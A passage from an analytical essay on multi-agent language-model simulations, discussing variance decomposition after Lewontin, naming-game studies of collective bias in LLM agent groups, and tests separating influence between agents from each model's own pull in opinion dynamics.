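Now suppose the second context occurs in 90% of runs with either prompt. Runs with the second prompt average 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 80 = 74%, while those with the first still average 20%. The overall average is 47%, each prompt's average is 27 points from it, and the variance due to the prompt is 27² = 729. The context and the joint effect contribute 81 each, so the total is 891. The prompt's share has risen from 33% to 82%, although the agents still behave as the first table shows.

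| How often the second context occurs | Prompt | Context | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| 50% of runs | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% of runs | 82% | 9% | 9% |

Two laboratories could therefore run the same agents and do the arithmetic correctly, yet one could report that the prompt explains almost nothing and the other that it explains almost everything.

A high share is also a poor guide to what would happen if somebody intervened. If the second context occurred in 99% of runs, the prompt would account for 98% of the variance, but switching every run to the first context would remove the prompt's effect completely. Lewontin makes the same point about heritability, the share of a trait's variance associated with genetic differences. Even when heritability is 100%, a simple change of environment may alter the trait entirely, which is how inborn diseases of metabolism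 can be treated.

Lewontin also shows that holding one source of variation fixed can increase the total variance. In the example with equal mixing, the total variance is 675. If an experimenter holds the context fixed at the second value, half the runs cooperate 20% of the time and half 80%, and the variance rises to 900. Holding the context at the first value reduces the variance to zero. Someone who knows only that the context accounts for a third of the variance cannot tell which will happen.

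### When the prompt affects the context

The example assumes that the two contexts are equally likely with either prompt. This is rarely true in real groups, because agents with different prompts write different messages. Lewontin saw the same difficulty in genetics, where a heat-sensitive animal may seek out cooler places. Other individuals can also create a link between genes and environment. In his example, genes for skin colour lead to discrimination in hiring, which leads to low income, and economic success would be counted as heritable in an analysis of variance.

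Psychologists use "interaction" for both a joint effect and this kind of mutual influence. Krahe reports that most interactionists considered mutual influence closer to their theory, but that the great majority of their studies measured only joint effects, mainly because they lacked suitable methods for studying mutual influence. Ferrarotti and colleagues include mutual influence in their formal model. At each step, an exchange function turns the internal states of all the agents into the social information that each agent receives.

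In the extreme case, the first prompt always leads to the first context and the second prompt to the second, so an observer sees only runs with 20% cooperation and runs with 80%. The runs would look the same whether the prompt alone caused the difference, the messages alone did, or both were necessary, as in the table above. In a fishery, changing every agent's goal sentence could come close to this extreme case.

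Swapping the messages between agents with different prompts supplies the missing combinations of prompt and messages, but only for the next reply. Part of the prompt's effect also passes through the messages. An analyst measuring the prompt's total effect will include that part, as will one measuring the effect of the messages, so adding their results would count it twice.

### What a share can still be used for

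A defender of variance shares can accept all of this and reply that a share describes a stated population of runs. Suppose a company runs thousands of groups and knows how often each prompt and context occurs. If the prompt accounts for 82% of the variance, anyone predicting the outcome of the company's next run should look at the prompt first. The number becomes misleading only when the company changes its mix of prompts and contexts, or when another company with different customers uses it.

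Philosophers have continued the dispute in similar terms. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population, even if it makes no sense to credit genes or environment alone in an individual case. But in a later paper, Northcott argues that the analysis of variance is the wrong way to measure the strength of causes, and proposes a different one.

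Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects of genes and environment simply add up. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so the mixture does not affect it. The same would be true of agents if the second prompt always added 30 points of cooperation and the second context always added another 30, so that the four cells were 20%, 50%, 50% and 80%. A researcher who measured the 30 points in one population could then use the figure in any other.

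Strictly, only the 30 points carry over, not the shares. With equal mixing, prompt and context would each account for half of the variance. With the second context in 90% of runs, the prompt would account for about 74%, because a context that hardly varies cannot explain much variation. But without a joint effect, anyone who knows the two effects and the new mixture can calculate the new shares. If joint effects are small, the calculation will be nearly right.

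This makes the size of joint effects the central question, and a small share is poor evidence that they are small. In the invented example, the joint effect's share falls from a third to 9% when the second context occurs in 90% of runs, and to 1% when it occurs in 99%, even though the second prompt still works in only one of the two contexts. Lewontin warns against this inference because an analysis over a narrow range of conditions usually underestimates the joint effects over the whole range. He also rejects, as a prejudice, the argument that we should start by assuming effects add up because that is the simplest assumption.

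Some studies of language models divide the variance in a way that does not show how large the joint effects are. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), which gave models situational judgment tests, the scenario accounts for about 39% of the variation in responses and the persona for about 3.7%, but any joint effect of the two is mixed with everything else in the remaining 57%. A design that crosses the factors can give a better estimate of joint effects if it repeats each combination. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) combines six personality conditions with three roles and three styles of expression, and warns that naming a trait in the prompt does not ensure that the trait shows in the dialogue.

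The size of a joint effect also depends on which outcome is measured. In GovSim, Llama-3-70B or GPT-4o agents ran fisheries with and without the added sentence about overfishing. If those four setups are equally common, the model, the sentence and their joint effect each account for a third of the variance between the setups' average survival times, as in the invented example. If the outcome is tons of fish caught, the sentence accounts for 58%, the model for 41% and the joint effect for only 1%.

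Even a complete table of outcomes could show that the second prompt works in the second context without showing which of the prompt's words are responsible. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, similarly criticises Lewontin's examples for blurring the effects of a genotype or a location with the measurable factors behind them.

Still, researchers who study agents can get much closer to the full table than geneticists could. Lewontin thought it impossible to measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same person in several environments. Even for fruit flies he had little data, mainly from a 1944 experiment that measured how the survival of larvae with different chromosomes changed with temperature and found that many of the curves crossed. An experimenter can put copies of the same model into every combination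 of prompt and starting context, and run the rare combinations as often as the common ones.

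## Does an agent's behaviour alone predict what the group will do?

Researchers can measure Lewontin's norm of reaction, the complete table of responses to every condition, for a language-model agent if the game is simple enough. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of letters in the 2025 naming game with just two words. They recorded how four models respond to every history an agent can have in this game, then simulated groups using the recorded responses instead of the models.

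The results give some support to both the trained-prior and the interaction explanations. The word an agent picks first is often a poor predictor of the word its group will settle on. But an agent's responses to all possible histories, together with the rule for who meets whom, usually predict the group's choice.

### An agent as a table with 1,365 rows

The payoffs and the prompt are nearly the same as in the 2025 study, and each agent again remembers its last five encounters. An encounter can go four ways, because the agent and its partner can each have said either word. The points follow from the words, so they add no further possibilities. An agent that has had h encounters therefore has one of 4ʰ possible memories, and with a limit of H = 5 the total is

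1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365

The 1 is the empty memory of an agent that has met nobody yet.

For each memory, Flint and colleagues gave the model the prompt and read its logits, the scores that a model computes for every possible next token. The prompt asks for the word first and the reason afterwards, so they knew where in the reply the word would come. They kept only the logits of the two words, w₁ and w₂, and turned them into the probability q of saying the first one:

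q = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T))

T is the temperature, here 0.5. With equal logits, the agent says each word half the time. If the first word's logit is higher by 1, the agent says that word 88% of the time. If the model had given its reasons first, the probability would also have depended on those reasons, and one reading of the logits per memory would not have been enough.

A simulated agent no longer needs a language model. The code looks up the agent's memory in the table, draws a word using the listed probabilities, and adds both players' words to the memory. Once the memory is full, each new encounter replaces the oldest one.

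This shortcut seems sound. In the preprint of the same title, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the table with 1,000 live answers from Phi-4 for each of 64 memories. The two differed significantly for 4 memories, when chance alone would produce about 3. The team also ran groups of live models in three cases, including one in which the group reversed its members' preference. The results were close to the simulated ones, though these group tests were small, with 20 or 50 runs at each group size.

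### Bias amplified, created and reversed

The study tested GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) and Llama-3.1-70B on eleven word pairs that touch on social stereotypes, such as "man" and "woman". In each pair, the researchers call the word that groups favour "strong" and the other "weak". They compared each model's first choices with the outcomes of 1,000 runs in groups of 24.

Interaction between agents can amplify a bias, create one among neutral agents or reverse one. Llama and GPT-4o agents both initially prefer "Mexican" to "American", and their groups settle on "Mexican" even more often than those first choices would suggest. Neither model initially prefers "White" or "African", but groups of both favour "African". Agents of both models initially prefer "straight" to "gay", but their groups favour "gay".

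A standard version of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed bias regardless of what it remembers, produces only amplification. The other two patterns probably require agents whose preferences change with their history, like the Llama-3.1 agents that favoured M after two failures.

The pair "her" and "his" is the best evidence that agents' first choices poorly predict what the group will do. The four models have nearly identical first choices, but Qwen and Phi-4 groups settle on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settle on "his".

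The number of agents matters too. The table shows how often GPT-4o groups chose "African", the strong word, over "White".

| Number of agents | Probability of settling on the strong word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

The same trend held for every model and pair. As groups grew, the strong word won more often, until it won every run that reached agreement. The group size needed for this varied widely. Two Llama agents were enough for "short" and "tall", but Qwen groups choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000.

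Group size can change which word the agents favour. Llama's switch from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more, so a test with four agents would not have shown it.

Small groups are less predictable because a few early matches can fill most of the agents' memories with one word. In large groups such accidents average out. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), which studied a naming game without rewards, likewise found that larger populations suppress random drift.

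### How one table can lead to opposite results

Agents that choose between two words, A and B, can agree on one in a small group and on the other in a large group, even when their responses are the same. A hypothetical agent that remembers only its last encounter shows how this can happen.

| What the agent remembers | Probability that it says A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| Both said A | 100% |
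| Both said B | 0% |
| It said A and its partner said B | 70% |
| It said B and its partner said A | 50% |

The agent's first choice favours B by three to one. After a mismatch it leans slightly towards A.

In a group of two, both agents say B in their first encounter 56% of the time, and then they say B forever. Both say A 6% of the time, and otherwise they mismatch. After a mismatch, they next agree on A with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% and on B with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. If they mismatch again, the odds stay the same, so mismatched pairs end up on A 70% of the time. Overall, the pair settles on B in about 68% of runs.

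In a very large group, two agents that match on B will soon meet other partners, so their match doesn't settle anything. Let p be the share of choices that are A. If time is measured in encounters per agent, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = (0.7 + 0.5 − 1) × p(1 − p) = 0.2 × p(1 − p)

This is positive as long as both words are in use, so A keeps gaining. It starts at 25%, reaches 50% after five or six encounters per agent, and passes 95% after about 20. The group settles on A even though its members initially prefer B. The first choice affects only where p starts and therefore how long the change takes.

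### The equation for a large group

Flint and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the real tables. Their mean-field equation, which treats the group as infinitely large so that luck averages out, has one line for each possible memory k:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is k. The term −xₖ subtracts the agents that had memory k before their latest encounter, because every encounter rewrites the memory. The double sum adds the agents whose memory is k after the encounter, including any that had it already.

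Inside the sum, xᵢxⱼ is the probability that an agent with memory i meets a partner with memory j. This pairing rule is a product because any agent can meet any other, so an agent's memory doesn't predict its partner's.

Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. It comes directly from the table. If the agent reaches memory k by saying the first word and hearing the first word, Pₖ(i, j) is q(i) × q(j), the probability that both agents say it. If the agent reaches k by saying the first word and hearing the second, the value is q(i) × (1 − q(j)). The other two cases work the same way, and if one encounter cannot turn i into k, the value is zero.

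A group in full agreement stays there if an agent that remembers five matches on a word always repeats it, but the agreement may not survive a disturbance. When a few agents have picked up the other word, the consensus is stable if their number shrinks and unstable if it grows. The researchers check this by calculating the growth rate of a very small disturbance, called the largest eigenvalue, which is negative for a stable consensus and positive for an unstable one. In the invented example, it is −0.2 for agreement on A and 0.2 for agreement on B.

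The table gives three cases with the eigenvalues from the preprint.

| Model and pair | Agreement on the first word | Agreement on the second word | Large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: straight, gay | 0.255 (unstable) | −0.060 (stable) | Settle on "gay" |
| GPT-4o: White, African | −0.616 (stable) | −0.918 (stable) | Settle on "African" |
| Llama: less, more | 0.207 (unstable) | 0.169 (unstable) | Never settle |

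Llama's preference for "straight" cannot last in a large group because agreement on that word is unstable. But according to the equation, a large GPT-4o group that already agreed on "White" would return to it after a small disturbance, and groups reach "African" only because they start with empty memories. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing the agents' starting memories as well as the table and the pairing rule.

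This dependence on history is common. In the preprint's figures, both kinds of agreement are stable for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4, but for only two with Llama.

### What each side can claim

A supporter of the trained prior can point out that every number in the table comes from a model answering one prompt, with a history written by the researchers and no other agent present. The behaviour of groups of thousands is then calculated from these answers, so Llama's reversal at six agents follows from how a single Llama agent responds.

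The study's predictions come from evaluating single agents, so the university's announcement overstates the role of interaction. In it, Quadir, a communications officer at City St George's, University of London, writes that a model aligned on its own can still produce outcomes nobody chose when deployed with copies of itself, and that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal it". The quoted claim is fair for ordinary tests, which ask a model a question without any history. Andrea Baronchelli, the senior author, compares the problem to trying to understand a traffic jam by studying one car, but someone who knew how that car responds at every speed and distance from the car in front could work out a good deal about jams.

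Someone who thinks interaction matters can reply that no row of the table contains the group's choice. Most rows describe what an agent would do after some history, and the histories that occur depend on whom the agents meet and what their partners say. The number of agents also passes the interventionist test for a cause, because going from four Llama agents to six changes the favoured word even when the model, prompt and pairing rule stay the same. The model passes the same test, because replacing Phi-4 with GPT-4o changes the favoured word from "her" to "his".

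The disagreement is partly about what "prior" means. If it means an agent's first choice, the reversals show that it does not determine what the group does, but if it means everything the weights dispose an agent to do, it covers every result in the table. Flint and colleagues' claim that collective bias cannot be reduced to individual tendencies is ambiguous in the same way, as is the 2025 study's claim about agents in isolation.

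A complete table unsurprisingly works, because a model with fixed weights is a function of its input. It is less obvious that a table of manageable size is enough.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested what happens when researchers leave something out of their description of an agent's behaviour. Their agents, which ran on one small model and had no memory, decided whether to share a political post after reading how many of the accounts they followed supported it. When 2 of 10 accounts did, an agent shared the post at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 did, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Both fractions are 20%, so a table that listed sharing probabilities only by the fraction of supporting accounts would have given the same probability in both cases.

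The measured responses closely predicted how far posts spread among 1,000 live agents when they accounted for the number of contacts, although two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. Averaging over the number of contacts usually overestimated how easily posts spread. For a post about gun rights on a sparse network, it underestimated this and missed a cascade that reached most of the agents. Baumann and Starnini conclude that a response is a property of an agent in its context rather than of the agent alone. That seems right, but researchers can still measure the response by describing that context to a single agent.

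### Changing who meets whom

The word-pair simulations assume full mixing, in which any two agents can meet. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tables but gives agents fixed neighbours. Since the agents' responses did not change, any difference in outcome comes from the pairing rule.

Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 favoured the same word on every network. The two exceptions were both GPT-4o word pairs. With full mixing, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with larger groups. When each agent had just four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. The winner between "tall" and "short" reversed in a similar way.

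The network sometimes also determined whether a group agreed at all. Fully mixed groups of Llama agents never settled on "young" or "old" at the sizes tested, from 1,000 to 100,000 agents, but groups in which each agent had four fixed neighbours always did. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every encounter, the groups again failed to agree. Unlike reshuffled neighbours, fixed neighbours share a history, so an agent's memory carries information about its partner's, and the product xᵢxⱼ no longer gives the right probability.

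These results suggest that the table is the main influence on which word wins, at least for these models and pairs. But the table alone is not enough to predict the winner, because the same GPT-4o responses produced opposite conventions.

One of the network results does not fit the stability figures. Fully mixed groups of 10,000 Llama agents that began in complete agreement on "short" abandoned it without any dissenters, although the preprint gives that consensus an eigenvalue of about −0.07, which should make it stable. The stability analysis assumes that agents whose memory is full of matches always repeat the word. If Llama occasionally produces "tall" even then, full agreement is not quite an equilibrium, which might explain the mismatch.

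### Where the table stops being practical

A complete table was possible here because there were only two words. With the ten letters of the 2025 game, an encounter would have 100 possible results, and five-encounter memories would require about 10 billion rows. When agents write free text, as in the fishery, nobody could list all the contexts. Flint and colleagues did test a version in which agents also exchanged short reasons for their choices. Neutral agents still produced biased groups, and the bias still grew with group size, but the researchers have yet to test fully whether reversals occur in that version.

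For richer settings, researchers have to replace the full table with a fitted summary. Its errors can accumulate, because if it gets one agent's reply slightly wrong, that reply enters other agents' simulated histories and affects what they do next. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, examined this using 9,455 published runs in which 32 agents updated their opinions. Adding the neighbours' opinions to the summary improved predictions of individual updates in all 16 settings. It also improved group forecasts on new questions overall, but that gain depended on the conditions to which the summary was applied, so better predictions of single agents don't guarantee better predictions of the group.

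The agents in the word-pair study were also copies of one model. A mixed group would need a table for each model, and the pairing rule would have to specify how often the models meet. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that the stronger model's convention takes over in mixed naming games, but left open whether researchers can measure that influence before running the group.

The responses did not depend on group size because the prompt never mentioned a group. They may depend on it when agents see what everyone thinks. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured such responses in groups of 20 to 500. The majority's influence stayed about the same or rose slightly in larger groups, while the models' own bias tended to fall. A table of responses measured at one group size could therefore be slightly wrong at another.

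Each table is also specific to one prompt. Flint and colleagues found similar patterns with different payoffs, memory lengths and temperatures, but describing the game differently could change the probability in any row. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) warns that any wording can introduce its own bias. The table therefore reflects both the weights and the prompt, so it is hard to use as evidence about the trained prior alone.

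Flint and colleagues suggest that individual bias may reflect patterns in the pretraining data, but that post-training and the framing of the prompt probably contribute too, and that these contributions are hard to separate in their setting. All four of their models had been through post-training, and the main comparisons used one prompt. An experimenter could compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version by extracting a full table from each under two descriptions of the game. Running groups from the four resulting tables under the same pairing rule would show whether the winning word changes with the post-training, with the description, or only with a particular combination of the two.

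## Can influence between agents be told from a pull the model brings with it?

When agents argue in free text, researchers usually have to infer why the agents' opinions changed from the opinions they express during a run. Suppose ten agents running on the same model start with different opinions on nuclear power and end with the same one. Their final agreement doesn't show whether they persuaded one another or each drifted separately towards an opinion the model already favours.

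*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) proposes a test to distinguish influence between agents from a pull already present in the model. The paper is a single-author preprint that uses groups of six to ten agents, often with only three to five runs per condition. Its numbers are therefore provisional, but the reasoning behind the test is easier to check.

### Starting groups in different places

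The experimenter runs the same discussion with groups that start at different average opinions, then compares each group's final average with its initial one. If the agents only average one another's opinions, a group that starts higher should end higher. If the model pulls every agent to the same opinion, all the groups should end at the same average.

Yang puts opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 and assumes that each agent's next opinion is a weighted mix:

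next opinion = γ × (neighbours' average) + (1 − γ − η) × (own initial opinion) + η × p

Here p is the opinion the model gives when asked alone, γ is the weight on the neighbours and η is the weight on p. This rule is an assumption about how agents behave, whereas the mean-field equation for the word games used measured responses.

The next step is to average the rule over the whole group. If all agents have equal influence overall, the average of the neighbours' averages is just the group's average. Once a group that started at an average of m₀ has settled at m,

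m = γm + (1 − γ − η)m₀ + ηp

Subtracting γm from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives

m = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp, where κ = η/(1 − γ)

Plotted against m₀, the final average is a straight line with slope 1 − κ. The bias, meaning how far the average has moved, is

m − m₀ = κ(p − m₀)

Suppose the agents discuss what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, and the model's own answer is 71.

| κ | Final average from a start of 15 | Final average from a start of 90 | Slope |
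|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 90 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 80.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 71 | 71 | 0 |

The slope is more reliable than the average bias. If the groups had started at 52 and 90, a complete pull to 71 would have moved one up by 19 points and the other down by 19, so the average bias would have been zero.

### Why a slope of 1 does not prove influence

Let a be the weight on an agent's own initial opinion, 1 − γ − η. Then 1 − γ equals η + a, so

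κ = η/(η + a)

The slope compares the model's pull with the agent's attachment to its initial opinion, and does not depend on the weight given to neighbours. Agents that ignored each other and never changed their minds would also have a slope of 1. Yang calls a slope of 1 with no bias "real" averaging, but an experimenter also has to see the agents' opinions move closer together to conclude that they influenced one another.

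Neighbours can still affect κ indirectly. If η is 0.1 and the agents ignore their neighbours, κ is 0.1. If they give their neighbours a weight of 0.8, only 0.1 is left for their initial opinions, and κ rises to 0.5. The model's pull has more effect because the agents put less weight on their initial opinions. A low slope can therefore result from the trained prior and the influence between agents together.

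An intermediate slope also depends partly on how many rounds the experiment ran. Yang found that Claude and GPT-5.5 agents put almost no weight on their initial opinions and adjusted their latest ones instead. In that case, even a weak pull eventually brings the group to p, and the slope after t rounds is (1 − η)ᵗ. With η at 0.1, the slope is 0.66 after four rounds and 0.12 after twenty.

### Debatable claims and settled facts

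Yang tested four models on six claims. On remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, the slopes were close to 1 and no average moved by more than 1.5 points. The slopes are better evidence that the model's pull was weak than the small shifts in the averages, which alone would prove little because a model's own opinion on such claims might be near the middle of the scale.

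The models differed on settled facts. The table gives the bias for two false claims and the slope for three numerical facts. Yang also tested the numerical facts on a fifth model, Qwen3.7-Max.

| Model | Earth is flat (bias) | Vaccines harmful (bias) | Water on Earth, 71% (slope) | Water in the body, 60% (slope) | Oxygen in air, 21% (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −46.2 | −28.3 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
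| GPT-5.5 | −46.1 | −26.6 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −18.4 | −6.5 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | – | – | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Claude's result for the flat Earth fits the formula well. Its agreement was about 2 when it was asked alone, and the groups started at an average of about 48. A complete pull from 48 to 2 would give a bias of −46, and the measured bias was −46.2.

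In the flat-Earth test, the model's own opinion is at the very bottom of the scale, so a group that drifted down for any other reason would also stop there. The numerical facts avoid this problem, because a group that climbs from 15 to 71 and another that falls from 90 to 71 can't both have hit the end of the scale.

The results for water in the body are uncertain because they varied a lot across three runs. Yang also applies the criterion for a prior pull inconsistently. The criterion is a 95% interval that excludes zero. DeepSeek's result on vaccines (−6.5 ± 1.8) meets it, but Yang counts that case as averaging.

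### The study by Chuang and colleagues

Yang presents these results as a correction to *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). In that study, ten GPT-3.5 agents with different personas exchanged tweets in random pairs for 100 steps. They discussed 15 claims known to be true or false, and a classifier scored their opinions from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Groups ended at −1.33 on average when the claim was false and at 0.52 when it was true. Chuang and colleagues concluded that the model has an inherent bias towards accurate information.

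Yang objects that this conclusion confuses averaging on debatable claims with a prior pull on settled facts. That seems unfair, because Chuang and colleagues tested no debatable claims and listed this as a limitation. They also ran two checks. In one, agents gave their opinions ten times without contact, and the opinions still tended to move towards the truth. In the other, all ten agents started strongly convinced that global warming is a hoax, and the group still ended at −1.3. Both results suggest a pull from the model, which is the explanation Chuang and colleagues gave.

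The "re-analysis" consists of new runs on newer models. In these runs, the pull differed between models and was weak or absent on the debatable claims tested.

One of the 2023 results doesn't fit either account well. When the claim was that global warming is real and all ten agents began by strongly denying it, the group moved only from −2 to −1.2. The pull toward the fact was much weaker than when the claim was that global warming is a hoax. Chuang and colleagues suspected that training teaches models to refute false statements more than to endorse true ones. If so, a model's "own opinion" on a subject may depend on how the claim is worded, and a single number may not describe it.

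### When the pull is knowledge

Yang calls a consensus that the prior dominates an "artifact". The word suits a simulation of people who believe that the Earth is flat, since the agents fail to play their parts. It suits the water question much less well, because a slope of 0 on known facts is the better result for a group that is supposed to answer questions correctly. A committee of geographers would end up at 71% whatever number they were given at the start, and nobody would call their agreement an artifact. Gemini agents that start with an average of 15% and stay there would pass the test as genuine averagers, even though their answer is wrong.

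"Prior-dominated" is a more neutral description that leaves open whether the prior is right. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, studied groups of three agents that diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms. Each agent repeatedly revised its answer after rereading it alongside one neighbour's. They estimated a hidden "anchor" for each agent, an opinion that keeps pulling it regardless of its neighbour, and checked whether anchors estimated from two runs helped predict a third. For Llama-3.1-70B, the anchor model explained 44% of the variation in the new run's opinion changes, against about 5% for models without a hidden anchor. It gave no improvement on average for Qwen3-32B and made predictions much worse for gpt-oss-20b.

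Llama's groups reached the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models. With only ten diseases, the gap could be chance, but there is no sign that Llama, the model with the clearest pull, was pulled towards the right diagnosis.

Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchor because agents sometimes became more confident than any of them had been at the start. In one run, their confidence in a COVID diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93, which averaging cannot produce. But agents could also become more confident by hearing new reasons from their neighbours for a diagnosis they already favour. Having each agent reread only its own answers would show how much confidence rises without neighbours.

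### One neighbour and a group of neighbours

The slope test leaves out the weight on neighbours, so Yang measures influence separately. The experimenter gives an agent a fixed opinion, tells it a neighbour's opinion, and changes only the neighbour's opinion from trial to trial. The coupling gain is the slope of the agent's new opinion plotted against the neighbour's. With a gain of 0.15, raising the neighbour's opinion by 20 points raises the agent's new opinion by 3 points.

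The gain was 0.15 for Claude, 0.18 for GPT-5.5, 0.25 for Gemini, 0.28 for Qwen and 0.43 for DeepSeek. The uncertainty was far smaller than most of the differences between models, and paraphrasing the prompt had little effect. However, an impersonal number moved the agents about as much as a neighbour's opinion did (0.50 against 0.47 for DeepSeek, 0.09 against 0.11 for Claude). The gain therefore measures how an agent responds to a number as evidence, and that response may not be specifically social.

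When six agents discussed an issue in free text, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended with average spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points, while groups of the other three models stayed 59 to 76 points apart. DeepSeek was one of those three, although its high gain suggests that its groups should converge most easily.

Yang measured how far an agent moved when it read free-text opinions from a whole group. This test was closer to the actual discussion, and it ranked the models in the right order. The group pull was 0.22 for Claude, 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and at most 0.01 for the others. Across 16 models, including 11 with public weights, group pull correlated with the final spread at r = −0.70, so groups of more easily moved agents tended to end closer together. About half of the variation between models remains unexplained. For example, Mixtral-8x22B had a high group pull, but its groups stayed divided.

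The single-neighbour measurement failed because it differed from the discussion in two ways, and both changed the agents' responses. Replacing the neighbour's number with a written argument raised GPT-5.5's gain from 0.18 to 0.35 and lowered DeepSeek's from 0.43 to 0.27. Replacing one numerical neighbour with five raised Claude's gain from 0.15 to 0.42 and GPT-5.5's from 0.18 to 0.67. Responses to the political posts that Baumann and Starnini studied also depended on the number of contacts.

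Yang proves that agents which only add up or average their neighbours' influence cannot respond to one neighbour while ignoring a group that agrees. DeepSeek came close to doing this, and across 15 models the gain from one neighbour was negatively correlated with the group pull (−0.48, p = 0.07). Yang suggests that an agent's response may depend on how much its neighbours agree. The evidence is weak, since the correlation could be chance. It also compares one neighbour's number with a group's text, so the form of the message changes along with the number of neighbours.

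### Agents that drift without talking

Group pull predicts whether opinions come together, but opinions can come together without any influence between agents. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) tested this in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* by removing the discussion. Ten agents with one-sentence personas answered the same six survey questions about subsidies for electric cars in each of 20 rounds. The researchers combined the answers into a score from −1 to 1. The spread of the scores (their standard deviation) started at 0.47, and the table shows its final value.

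| Model | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | about 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | about 0.27 |

Claude Opus 5 agents reached the same degree of agreement with or without discussion, whereas GPT-4.1 agents drifted apart unless they talked. Someone who saw only the discussions would therefore wrongly conclude that the Claude Opus 5 agents persuaded one another much more than the GPT-4.1 agents did. Discussion kept the opinions of Claude Sonnet 5 agents further apart than they would otherwise have been.

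The result was different when Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave agents personas firmly committed to one side. Every Claude Opus 5 agent kept to its side for all 20 rounds without discussion, but 40% ended on the other side when there was discussion. So agreement under these personas came mainly from discussion, while under the other set it came mainly from the model's own drift.

Agents in the control see no messages from other agents, but they also write no statements of their own, and writing an argument might itself change an agent's later answers. Letting agents write statements that no other agent reads would separate the two effects.

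Another approach is to estimate both influence and pull in one statistical model. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements for five rounds. Their model divides each change of opinion into four parts: a move towards the partner's opinion, a move towards the LLM's usual position on the topic (the topic pull), a tendency to agree with any statement, and a pull on the second speaker towards the first speaker's initial opinion. They used each statement in a positive and a negated form to separate the topic pull from the tendency to agree. In most of the six LLMs they tested, the topic pull was the largest part and the partner's influence was the second largest.

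Brockers and colleagues also changed the pull by fine-tuning versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages with different opinions about climate change. The position on which agents converged shifted towards the opinion in the training messages. This is more direct evidence that the pull comes from the weights than any curve fitted to finished discussions.

Researchers can also try to choose options for which the model has no preference. *Who Is the Influencer?* uses meaningless five-letter labels in its naming game, which removes preferences based on what the words mean, and its prompt mentions no reward or goal of agreement. But Llama-3.1 favoured M over Q only after certain histories, so meaningless labels do not guarantee that the model will be neutral.

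### Coordination that makes agents differ

All these tests measure whether agents become more alike, but influence can also lead them to take different roles. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; ICLR 2026) studies a game in which agents have to differ to succeed. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's choices and don't know how many players there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 64, the group misses it when all ten agents choose 6 (a total of 60) or all choose 7 (a total of 70), but reaches it when six choose 6 and four choose 7.

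Riedl's test uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Two variables can together carry information that neither carries alone. If two people each toss a coin, one coin reveals nothing about whether the results match, but the two coins together settle it. Information of this kind is called synergy, while redundancy is information that either variable would provide. For each pair of agents, Riedl divides what their current guesses predict about their next guesses into four parts:

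total = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundancy + synergy

Another measure covers the whole group:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

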